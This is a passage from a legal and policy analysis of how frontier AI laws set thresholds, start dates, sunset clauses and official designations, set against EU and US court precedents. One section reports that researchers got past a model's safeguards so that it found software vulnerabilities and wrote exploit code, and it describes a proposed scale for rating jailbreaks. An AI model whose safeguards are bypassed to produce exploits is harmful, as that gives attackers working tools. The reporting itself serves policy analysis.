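A condition without a backstop date would come closer to matching the certainty of a fixed date. The duties could not start until the standards existed, so legislators would have little reason to intervene. A company would know that it would never have to comply without a standard, but not whether the rules would start in 2027 or 2035. That might suit a small manufacturer that can adapt quickly once it has a standard to follow. It would be of little use to a company that has to decide now whether to design a medical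 device with a ten-year life around the rules. It would also let anyone who could delay the standards delay the law.

### The American dates

The American start dates have caused less trouble, partly because the state laws depend less on documents that other bodies write. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect three months later. A large frontier developer writes its own frontier AI framework, so it did not have to wait for a standards body to comply. New York's and Illinois's laws use the same approach, and most developers they cover will have had a year's practice complying with California's law by January 2027.

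Illinois's independent audits are more like the EU's high-risk rules, because a developer cannot do them alone. The 2028 start date gives auditors an extra year to learn how to assess a frontier developer. If there are too few qualified firms by then, developers could be in breach through no fault of their own, and Illinois legislators would face much the same choice as the EU's.

A company can know these dates and still not know which duties it will have, because its tier in New York and Illinois on January 1, 2027 will depend on its 2026 revenue. Duties also depend on a model's release date. New York requires a transparency report for a frontier model released on January 1, 2027, but not for one released a day earlier. This makes little practical difference if the developer also releases the model in California, where SB 53 already requires a report.

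American legislators can also postpone a law. In August 2025, Colorado's legislature moved the start of the state's AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by high-risk systems, from February 1 to June 30, 2026. If Congress displaced the frontier laws before 2028, the audits in the Illinois statute might never begin, even though the statute would still give a date for them.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. The Great American AI Act draft has a three-year clause, while the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes nine years. Supporters need a majority to keep a law with a sunset clause, whereas an ordinary law stays in force unless opponents win a majority to repeal it. A law with a sunset clause can therefore end simply because legislators are busy or cannot agree.

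The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks. It expired on September 30, 2025, during a budget dispute that had little to do with it. Congress revived it about six weeks later, but only until the end of January. Although the expiry date had been public for ten years, companies could not tell in September whether they would still be protected in October.

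Suppose a federal AI law took effect on January 1, 2027. With a three-year sunset clause, a developer planning in mid-2029 to release a model the following spring would not know whether the law would still apply. With a nine-year clause, that doubt would not arise until 2035. The longer period makes it easier to justify hiring permanent compliance staff or founding an auditing firm, but the shorter one forces Congress to revisit figures such as 10^26 operations before they have been out of date for long.

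When a federal law expires, the state laws it displaced could also apply again, because they usually stay on the books. A developer might then go from one set of federal duties to three sets of state duties overnight, unless Congress or the states have arranged a transition.

The European Commission's power to change the 10^25 FLOP threshold lasts for five years from August 1, 2024. Under the EU's amended text, it then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the first period ends. An American law with a sunset clause would instead end if legislators did nothing.

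## What happens when officials decide case by case?

Some duties begin only when an official decides they should, so a company's legal certainty depends on how the law limits that decision. The EU AI Act gives the European Commission criteria and a procedure for deciding whether a particular model is a systemic-risk model. In the United States, officials restricted models from two companies in June 2026, using a private letter for one company and an informal request for the other. They have since adopted a standard for covered models but will not publish it.

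### Article 52 of the AI Act

Suppose a company calculates on March 1 that its planned training run will take 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for the law to presume high-impact capabilities. Article 52 gives it two weeks to notify the Commission, so it has until March 15. The two weeks start when the company knows the model will meet the condition, which can be months before release.

The company can send an argument with its notification, but it has to show that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. If the argument is not well enough supported, the Commission must reject it, and the model remains a systemic-risk model. Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision. The duties apply in the meantime, so only the company loses money if the answer is slow.

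A developer gains little by not reporting a model, because the Commission can designate the model as soon as it learns of it and can also fine the developer.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Article 90 lets the panel send an alert if the model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. Article 52 mentions only alerts about a concrete risk. This difference looks like a drafting slip and has little effect, because the Commission can act on the same facts without an alert.

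The Commission must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before deciding. It must state the exact grounds for its decision, and the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

Once six months have passed since the Commission designated a model, the company can ask for a reassessment. It must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision, for example that the leading models have moved far ahead of its own. The Commission may decline to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the company must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 gives this right to companies whose models the Commission has designated, and does not mention companies that passed the compute threshold and failed to rebut the presumption.

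Under this procedure, a company knows who will decide, on what kinds of evidence, and when it will be heard, but not what the decision will be. Annex XIII lists seven criteria without weights, so a developer with 12,000 business users in the EU and mediocre benchmark results can't calculate whether it qualifies. Article 52 still probably meets the Court of Justice's requirement that a law define the limits of an official's discretion.

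Past decisions would help, but no designation or ruling on a rebuttal appears to be public as of early December 2026. The leading developers have little reason to argue that their best models are unremarkable, so the first real dispute is more likely to involve a company whose model has just crossed the threshold but is well behind the leaders.

### The June executive order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which creates a category of "covered frontier model" based on a model's ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks. The order does not define the term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out, and leaves officials to decide which models belong in the category. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking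 process and determine the threshold at which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials.

A threshold can be exact but secret. For example, the NSA might have settled on a score of 70 percent on a particular set of hacking tasks. That would be a rule in Kaplow's sense, but a developer that knows neither the tasks nor the score has no more certainty than under a vague standard.

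The order also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building would be covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can help the government choose those partners. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does. A developer that handed over a model on September 1 could expect to release it to partners by October 1, but the order gives no date by which it could sell to the public.

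The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that the government has no deadline for answering a developer's question. A developer also has few ways to challenge the answer, because the record is classified and the order sets no standard for designation. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

In return, participation is supposed to be optional. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes requiring a license or pre-release approval. The Congressional Research Service saw a risk of gaps in coverage if major developers declined. Declining became much less attractive ten days after Trump signed the order.

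### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity.

On Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department. The department uses these letters to notify a company privately that it now needs an export license for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department uses them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. This one required a license before any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees,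 could have access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic later learned, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

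Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government could check it. If the result is right, models that stayed on sale also had the ability described in the report, and a capability-based trigger applied evenly would have covered them too. The government has described its reasons only in general terms. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that the government assesses frontier models independently (S&P Global, 2026). In S&P Global's account, he did not give the committee a test that another developer could apply to its own model.

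The restriction ended in stages. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners that used Mythos 5. On June 30 he wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored access the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked a larger number of harmless programming requests. It had promised the government earlier access to its models, dedicated staff and a share of its computing power. Anthropic did not describe any of these steps as a condition for lifting the controls. Another company that received such a letter would therefore not know what it had to do to have the controls on its model lifted.

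Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is awkward because an order issued four weeks earlier had disclaimed any approval requirement.

### Could Anthropic have seen it coming?

On June 11, a careful lawyer would probably have told Anthropic that the export rules did not cover public access to a model. The law firm Mayer Brown sets out the two legal grounds for the letter in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.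 Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

It is also doubtful that getting an answer from a model on an American server counts as receiving an export. The department's export bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website. A bill now before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the bureau lacks that power today.

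The government's best reply is that foreign users could distill the model, so access may eventually give away the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished programs. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the letter on June 23, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

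Companies other than Anthropic therefore faced uncertainty too. Mayer Brown warned that if the department extended its reasoning, any company selling AI products over the internet could receive a similar letter, especially one whose products find software vulnerabilities.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

The government restricted the next model, GPT-5.6, without a letter. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

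OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not believe such a process should become the "long-term default". The government cleared a broad launch on July 8. Because OpenAI had consented, the government issued no order that the company could challenge and no official finding that others could read.

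OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that these events amount to licensing that is voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much friendlier to the technology industry, reached the same conclusion on the day of the limited launch.

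When Kessler testified, a congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they do not follow the order's procedure. After that answer, a company would take a large risk by releasing a leading model without asking first, whatever the order states about licensing.

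The Center for American Progress accepts that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its main worry is that, without public rules, a president could abuse this power by holding back one company's model and clearing a competitor's in which his family had invested. It gives no evidence that this has happened. But Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court over being designated a "supply chain risk", and without published criteria outsiders can't rule out that the dispute influenced the June letter.

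### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and showed it to the leading laboratories. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed on the meetings said a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. "State of the art" had no clear definition.

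If this account is right, developers can confidently apply only one part of the definition, the exclusion of open models. A company could escape review by publishing its model's weights, and nobody could then recall the model.

The framework was still secret in October. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress piece, listed the unknowns in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare. They included which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters because the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. A developer outside the framework can't tell whether joining would force it to give up such testing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported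 no change in early November.

Smaller laboratories are at the greatest disadvantage, because their largest competitors have read the rules. A company that expects to build its first covered model next year has to plan its security, launch date and contracts without having seen the rules. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reported critics' warnings that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

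Uncertainty about how long a review will take can cost a developer more than the review itself. If a new model would earn $5 million a day, a review that always took 30 days would cost $150 million in delayed sales, but the developer could avoid much of that by finishing its sales contracts and advertising during the review. A review that might take between 0 and 60 days could also average 30 days, but the developer could not promise any customer a starting date.

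### The case for flexibility and secrecy

The government's case for flexibility is that a dangerous ability can appear suddenly and officials may have to act within days. Commerce sent its letter three days after Anthropic released the models. According to Kessler, an "is informed" letter does not need the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that an export license application does. When a Republican congressman pressed him on the bureau's policies, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He did expect the government to write more rules on frontier releases.

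The case for secrecy is harder to assess, because the government has barely made it. Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) found it unclear whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid outside criticism or something else. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) says that in June the White House reportedly cited national security when it told the Commerce Department's AI testing center to stop publishing its evaluations. There are good reasons to keep some of this material secret, since hacking tasks are useful as a test only while they stay secret, and detailed results might show attackers which models to use.

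These reasons apply to the questions and results much more than to the definition of a covered model or the time the government has to respond. The NSA could publish the pass mark without publishing the tasks. Even if the test stayed classified, developers would know which models had to take it if a published rule required it for every model above 10^26 operations.

A writer for Semafor offered a less sinister explanation for the secrecy, which is that the government has not yet developed a method to hide. He compared the situation to the early airplanes of the 1920s. If he is right, developers are no better off, because even the companies inside the framework are dealing with officials who are still working out what they want.

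### Proposed limits on emergency powers

Commerce could reduce the uncertainty without new legislation. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could identify the technical parameters of concern, then publish them in a category of the export control list meant for newly controlled items. Developers would then have a common threshold to check against.

Anthropic has proposed a scale for judging "jailbreaks", techniques that get around a model's safeguards. The scale would score each one on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The technique in the Amazon report would presumably score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. The proposal would give companies and officials a shared vocabulary, but it would constrain the government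 only if a law set the score at which officials could act.

Other proposals leave the standard fairly general and rely on a court to check the official's decision. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would let the government act first. Senior officials named in the statute could halt the development, internal use or release of a model, or recall one already in use. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

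| Power | What officials must show | Who checks it | When the restriction starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 letter | Unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, or a need for interim controls | A court, if somebody sues | Immediately |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, beforehand | Once the court agrees |
| ARI's emergency order | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | A court, if the government wants more than 72 hours | Immediately |

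Under ARI's rules, the order against Anthropic would have lapsed at 5:21 p.m. on Monday, June 15, unless the government had gone to court by then. If the government had done so, the order would have stayed in force during a fast-tracked review, but would have lapsed if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. The actual restriction lasted 18 days without the government having to justify it to a judge.

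The government might still have won. In American administrative law, "substantial evidence" usually means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, which is a lower standard than showing that it is probably true. A judge applying that test could uphold an order she would not have made herself. ARI also leaves "severe harm" and the length of the fixed period to be defined.

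Anthropic's test is much stricter. If the flaws in the Amazon report were as minor as the company maintains, the government could not have met that test in June. Anthropic's proposed rule would therefore have kept its own models on the market, and safety advocates called its bill weaker than the main one before Congress. The imminence requirement is a particular difficulty. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon over the next two years poses a catastrophic risk, but a judge may not consider that risk imminent. Going to court first also takes time, during which a thief could copy the model or a developer could publish it.

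The choice between Anthropic's draft and ARI's blueprint depends on who should bear the harm from an error while the court decides. Anthropic's draft leaves the public at risk if the model is dangerous, while ARI's blueprint makes the developer and its customers bear the loss if the model is safe. For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, a mistaken 72-hour halt is expensive but reversible, which favors halting the model before the court decides, as ARI proposes.

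The Center for American Progress would add mandatory disclosure and perhaps a power for Congress to overturn a restriction. Disclosure would help other developers more than a closed court hearing would, because they could learn from each case what the government considers dangerous. Nolan reported that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to make these decisions "where it can be seen and questioned".

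Court review ends a mistaken order sooner but does not help a developer predict one. To make orders more predictable, ARI's blueprint requires each developer's safety framework to state the conditions for stopping development or release, under minimum standards that the government sets. Most halts would then follow from conditions the developer already knew, and officials would need the emergency power only for dangers the framework did not cover.

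## What have courts done with thresholds and designations?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a trigger in a frontier AI law, and the pending AI cases concern other issues. California's suit against OpenAI rests on general business and nuisance law. An Anthropic customer's suit over the June letter concerns the reach of export controls, and Anthropic's own suit over being designated a "supply chain risk" concerns military purchasing.

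The developers with the most money to sue are far above every threshold, so they gain nothing by disputing where the thresholds lie. A developer near the compute threshold has more reason to dispute it, but in the US states the dispute would usually be over a few reports that the developer can't be fined for omitting.

Courts have ruled on similar triggers for online platforms and financial companies. The closest precedents for the AI Act come from the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) and Digital Services Act (DSA), which both use numerical thresholds to identify the platforms that have extra duties.

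### ByteDance and the rebuttable presumption

The DMA regulates "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms connect businesses with consumers. Like the AI Act, it defines the category it regulates in words and uses numbers as evidence that something belongs to it.

| What makes a company a gatekeeper | When the DMA presumes it |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, with the same service in at least three member states |
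| A service that is an important gateway between businesses and users | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| An entrenched and durable position | Both user figures met in each of the last three years |

The Commission designated ByteDance, TikTok's owner, in September 2023. ByteDance challenged the decision in the EU's General Court, whose rulings can be appealed to the Court of Justice. According to the court's judgment in *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the threshold. ByteDance did not dispute the figures but argued that they gave a false picture. It said that its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, that most of its market value came from China, and that it was a challenger whose ideas Meta and Alphabet had copied.

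The General Court dismissed the case in July 2024, eight months after ByteDance filed it. A company that meets either the turnover or the market-value threshold cannot rebut the presumption merely by missing the other. The court also accepted that ByteDance's worldwide value, together with TikTok's many European users, showed its potential to make money from those users. TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, but it had since reached half the size of Facebook and of Instagram. *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Bytedance* (2024), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, adds that the Commission made some errors in assessing ByteDance's arguments, but that they did not make its decision unlawful.

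The judgment also settled, for now, how much a company must prove. Under the DMA, its arguments must "manifestly call into question" the presumption. The court required a "high degree of plausibility" and rejected ByteDance's view that doubts should be enough to make the Commission open a full investigation. It was less strict about the kind of evidence, which need not be figures as long as it relates directly to the thresholds. For an entrenched position, the DMA's preamble mentions only the number of years in which the company met the thresholds, and if no other evidence were admissible, no company could ever rebut the presumption that its position is entrenched.

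ByteDance has appealed. At a May 2026 hearing, it argued that it only had to call its gatekeeper status into question, not disprove it (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). On October 15, Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice without binding it, proposed dismissing the appeal. The opinion covers only part of ByteDance's case. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that Biondi would keep the "high degree of plausibility" standard but require the Commission to investigate whenever a company meets it. The company would also have to submit all its evidence with its notification. Schrepel, a critic of the DMA, notes that ordinary competition law puts the burden of proof on the authority and lets companies bring new evidence to court.

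Article 52 of the AI Act borrows wording from the DMA when it refers to "sufficiently substantiated" arguments and to models that "exceptionally" present no systemic risk. It omits the DMA's word "manifestly", which might lower the standard. But it also has no investigation stage, so an AI developer must convince the Commission outright, whereas ByteDance had to show only enough to get an investigation.

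Requiring companies to submit all their evidence with the notification would be harder on AI developers than on platforms. ByteDance had three years of user figures when it notified the Commission, but a developer that notifies before training can only forecast what its model will be able to do.

AI developers will probably also make arguments like ByteDance's about its Chinese business. For example, a developer that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP might claim that its model poses little risk in Europe because half the computation went into Chinese text. The Commission could answer that the threshold refers to the model's total computation, just as it told ByteDance that the DMA refers to a company's worldwide value. The developer would have a better argument if the model had performed poorly on benchmarks.

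### Zalando and the counting of users

A platform with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU becomes a "very large online platform" under the DSA, with extra duties to protect consumers and combat illegal content. Zalando, an online fashion shop, sells its own goods and lets other sellers offer theirs, but only the second activity makes it an online platform in the legal sense. The Commission counted more than 83 million users, while Zalando estimated about 30 million, based on the value of the other sellers' sales.

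The difference came from the shop's design. Zalando and other sellers shared a single page for some products, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size or another specification. Zalando could not show which visitors had seen the other sellers' information. The General Court therefore let the Commission treat all 83 million as having seen it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025).

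Zalando also argued that the rules were too uncertain, because the Commission had never adopted the detailed act on counting users that the DSA provides for. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* notes that the court rejected this argument, even though the DMA contains more detailed guidance on a related figure. Without such an act, each platform has to choose a reliable method itself. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act*, platforms often count only visitors who stay for a minimum time, which varies from 3 to 45 seconds and was 10 seconds for Zalando.

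That choice can decide a platform's status. If 5 percent of a site's 50 million monthly visitors leave within 3 seconds and 20 percent leave within 10, the site has 47.5 million users under a 3-second minimum and 40 million under a 10-second minimum. Only the first figure is above the threshold. The court evidently considered this much uncertainty acceptable.

Zalando appealed in November 2025. Its six grounds include legal certainty and a claim that the court reversed the burden of proof, as MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) reports. The burden-of-proof claim matters for AI because developers also run several activities on the same chips. Suppose a developer's records show 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and it says 40 percent of this went into answering customers' questions. If it is right, its training compute was 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU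 threshold. If it cannot separate the two activities and a court followed *Zalando*, the Commission could probably count the full 1.4 × 10^25 as training compute.

A week after its Zalando judgment, the General Court of the European Union showed in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) that the Commission has less freedom when it does the counting itself. Designated platforms pay an annual fee that depends on their number of users. The Commission had calculated those numbers using a common method that drew on two outside data companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. The court annulled the fee decision because the Commission had set out the method in individual decisions instead of a delegated act. The AI Act's detailed counting rules are currently in guidelines. If the Commission relied on them to decide that a model had crossed 10^25 FLOP, the developer could argue by analogy that such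 an important method also needs a delegated act. The analogy is imperfect because the guidelines are not presented as binding.

Courts have also ruled on what should be counted. In June 2026 the General Court held that the Commission could include people who also use Facebook when it counted the users of Messenger, Meta's chat service. In July it confirmed that Apple's App Store is one service, although Apple offers versions for different devices (Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026)). The court reasoned that all the versions serve the same purpose of connecting app developers with users. A laboratory that releases a large, a medium and a small version of a model could also face the question of whether they count as one. Shared purpose would be a poor test for AI, since nearly all chatbots have the same purpose. A better test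 would be whether the versions come from the same training run.

### Meta, MetLife and the duty to give reasons

Meta lost on Messenger but won on Marketplace, Facebook's section for classified advertisements. The Commission had treated Marketplace as a service through which businesses reach consumers. At the end of July 2023, five weeks before the designation, Meta limited how many listings each user could publish, which removed the criterion the Commission had used to identify business users. The Commission relied on the three previous years anyway. According to *The General Court annuls the decision designating Meta as a gatekeeper* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), this was an error of law, and the Commission's analysis of the changes was also not concrete enough for Meta to understand its reasons or for judges to review them.

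AI developers can change their products just as quickly. A company with 10,400 business users in the EU might close 500 accounts shortly before the Commission decided whether its model posed systemic risk. The Commission could still designate the model on other grounds, but under the Marketplace ruling it would have to explain why the change did not matter.

The best-known American case about a discretionary designation is *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). After the financial crisis, Congress created a council of financial regulators and let it place a nonbank company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress could threaten the country's financial stability. The statute lists factors for the council to consider but doesn't assign them weights, and the last is any other risk-related factor the council thinks appropriate. In December 2014 the council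 designated MetLife, one of the largest American insurers.

A federal district court in Washington rescinded MetLife's designation in March 2016. The council had committed in published guidance to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. For MetLife, it assumed the distress and examined only the consequences, without admitting that it had changed its approach. It also assumed that other companies would suffer serious losses, without estimating them properly, and refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. The court found each of these failures arbitrary.

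One part of the MetLife case concerned a numerical threshold. A company is eligible for designation only if financial activities account for at least 85 percent of its revenue or its assets. MetLife argued that its foreign insurance business did not count as financial. The court disagreed, though it accepted MetLife's separate argument about the reasons for its designation.

The government appealed but dropped the appeal in 2018, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right. The council rewrote its guidance in 2019 to require a cost-benefit analysis, and removed that requirement in 2023. The criteria for designating a company therefore changed twice under the same statute.

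The council lost partly because it had published a method and then departed from it. This gives officials a reason to publish less. If the Commerce Department announced that it would restrict only models scoring above 70 percent on a hacking test, a developer whose model was restricted after scoring 60 percent could cite the announcement against the department in court. An agency that publishes no criteria cannot contradict them, but it still has to give a court some reason for its decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, judges could examine the written finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

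### Vagueness in American law

Due process requires laws to give fair notice of what they cover, but courts allow business regulations to be vaguer than criminal laws. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982), an Illinois village required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. A shop that sold pipes and other goods argued that it could not tell which of them the ordinance covered. The US Supreme Court upheld the ordinance, reasoning that businesses can be expected to consult the law before they act and may be able to ask officials what it means. The Court said it tolerates more vagueness in laws with civil penalties than in those with criminal ones, and less in laws that threaten free speech.

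A threshold of 10^26 operations would pass this test easily. The phrase "designed for generality of output" is less clear, but probably clear enough for a civil law that applies to a few well-advised companies. The Court also held in *Hoffman Estates* that a business whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot challenge that law as vague for others. So OpenAI could not challenge the definition of a frontier model on the ground that a laboratory training models on protein data might be unsure whether the definition covers them.

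The more lenient standard still has limits. In *Fox*, retroactive enforcement failed even against large companies facing civil penalties, which came to about $1.24 million for one network and its stations. An agency that lowered a compute threshold in June would have similar trouble fining a company for not reporting a model it released in March, when the model wasn't covered.

A capability standard is most at risk of being struck down for vagueness when it carries prison terms. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess whether it was risky enough. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's list of traits that "could lead to" superintelligence is open to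 the same objection, because a judge would have to estimate the chance of producing something nobody has built. The sponsors could answer that the bill names six traits and that a jury can decide whether a system has one. That answer works well for a specific ability but less well for "greatly" accelerating research.

### Who decides what an unclear definition means?

If Congress used a vague term such as "frontier model", the agency in charge would normally want to define it more exactly. From 1984, the *Chevron* doctrine required federal courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts now decide for themselves what a statute means, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

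*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute about electric motors. A federal law required the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", but its definition did not settle how powerful a small motor could be. In 2010 the department chose a range of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court upheld the range because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's choice reasonable. Today a court would compare the two readings and choose the better one, unless it found that Congress had left the choice to the department.

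The same could happen with an AI threshold. Suppose Congress covered every model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, and an agency announced that 2.5 × 10^25 operations were enough to match that performance in 2026. A developer that had used 3 × 10^25 could argue that the correct figure was 4 × 10^25. A judge would then have to decide how fast training methods had improved, a question on which specialists disagree. Justice Elena Kagan raised this concern in her dissent in *Loper Bright*, objecting that the ruling would give courts a leading role in AI policy.

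Congress can largely avoid the problem by stating that an agency may define the term, but the scope of that power still depends on the wording. For example, the FRONTIER Act's power to raise thresholds by regulation would not clearly let an official replace training compute with a measure of inference.

Even with clear authority, an agency usually has to publish a proposed change, invite comments, answer them and wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. This can take from several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several more months. By then, a threshold proposed at the frontier could be far below it. An agency can skip steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the 30-day wait for new limits on chip sales to China. But a company can challenge the agency's claim of good cause in court,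 which may make a faster update less legally certain.

### How much Congress can hand over

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot give its power to make laws to the executive branch, but in practice it only has to provide an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. Several justices have wanted a stricter test, but in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) the Court upheld a fund for telephone and internet service by six votes to three. The challengers had argued that Congress needed to cap the amount the regulator could raise, but the Court did not require a numerical limit.

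A compute figure written into a statute delegates no power to an agency. A law that told an agency to define frontier models "in light of their risks to public safety" would probably also survive a nondelegation challenge, although Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Supreme Court said that Congress need not guide an agency in defining "country elevators", a type of grain store, but must give substantial guidance on air standards that affect the whole economy. By that reasoning, Congress would need to give more guidance for a definition that determines who may release a model than for one that only determines who files a report.

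If a statute covered any model scoring 80 percent on the latest version of a private organization's benchmark, that organization could change the law's scope by writing harder questions. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court allowed the regulator to use a private company to calculate charges because the regulator kept the final say. An AI law could similarly require an agency to approve each version of the benchmark.

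The major questions doctrine limits the powers an agency can claim under an old or general statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before the EPA could push electricity generation away from coal nationwide. A regulator that used a general power over unfair trade practices to license all models trained with more than 10^26 operations would face the objection that Congress had not clearly authorized it to do so. So might the Commerce Department, if it keeps using export law to control public access to models. In response, its lawyers could cite Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote in *Consumers' Research* that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy.

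These limits bind Congress and federal agencies. States have their own rules on delegation, but SB 53 is hard to challenge on this ground because the legislature set the figures itself.

### Laws that start when an official finds a fact

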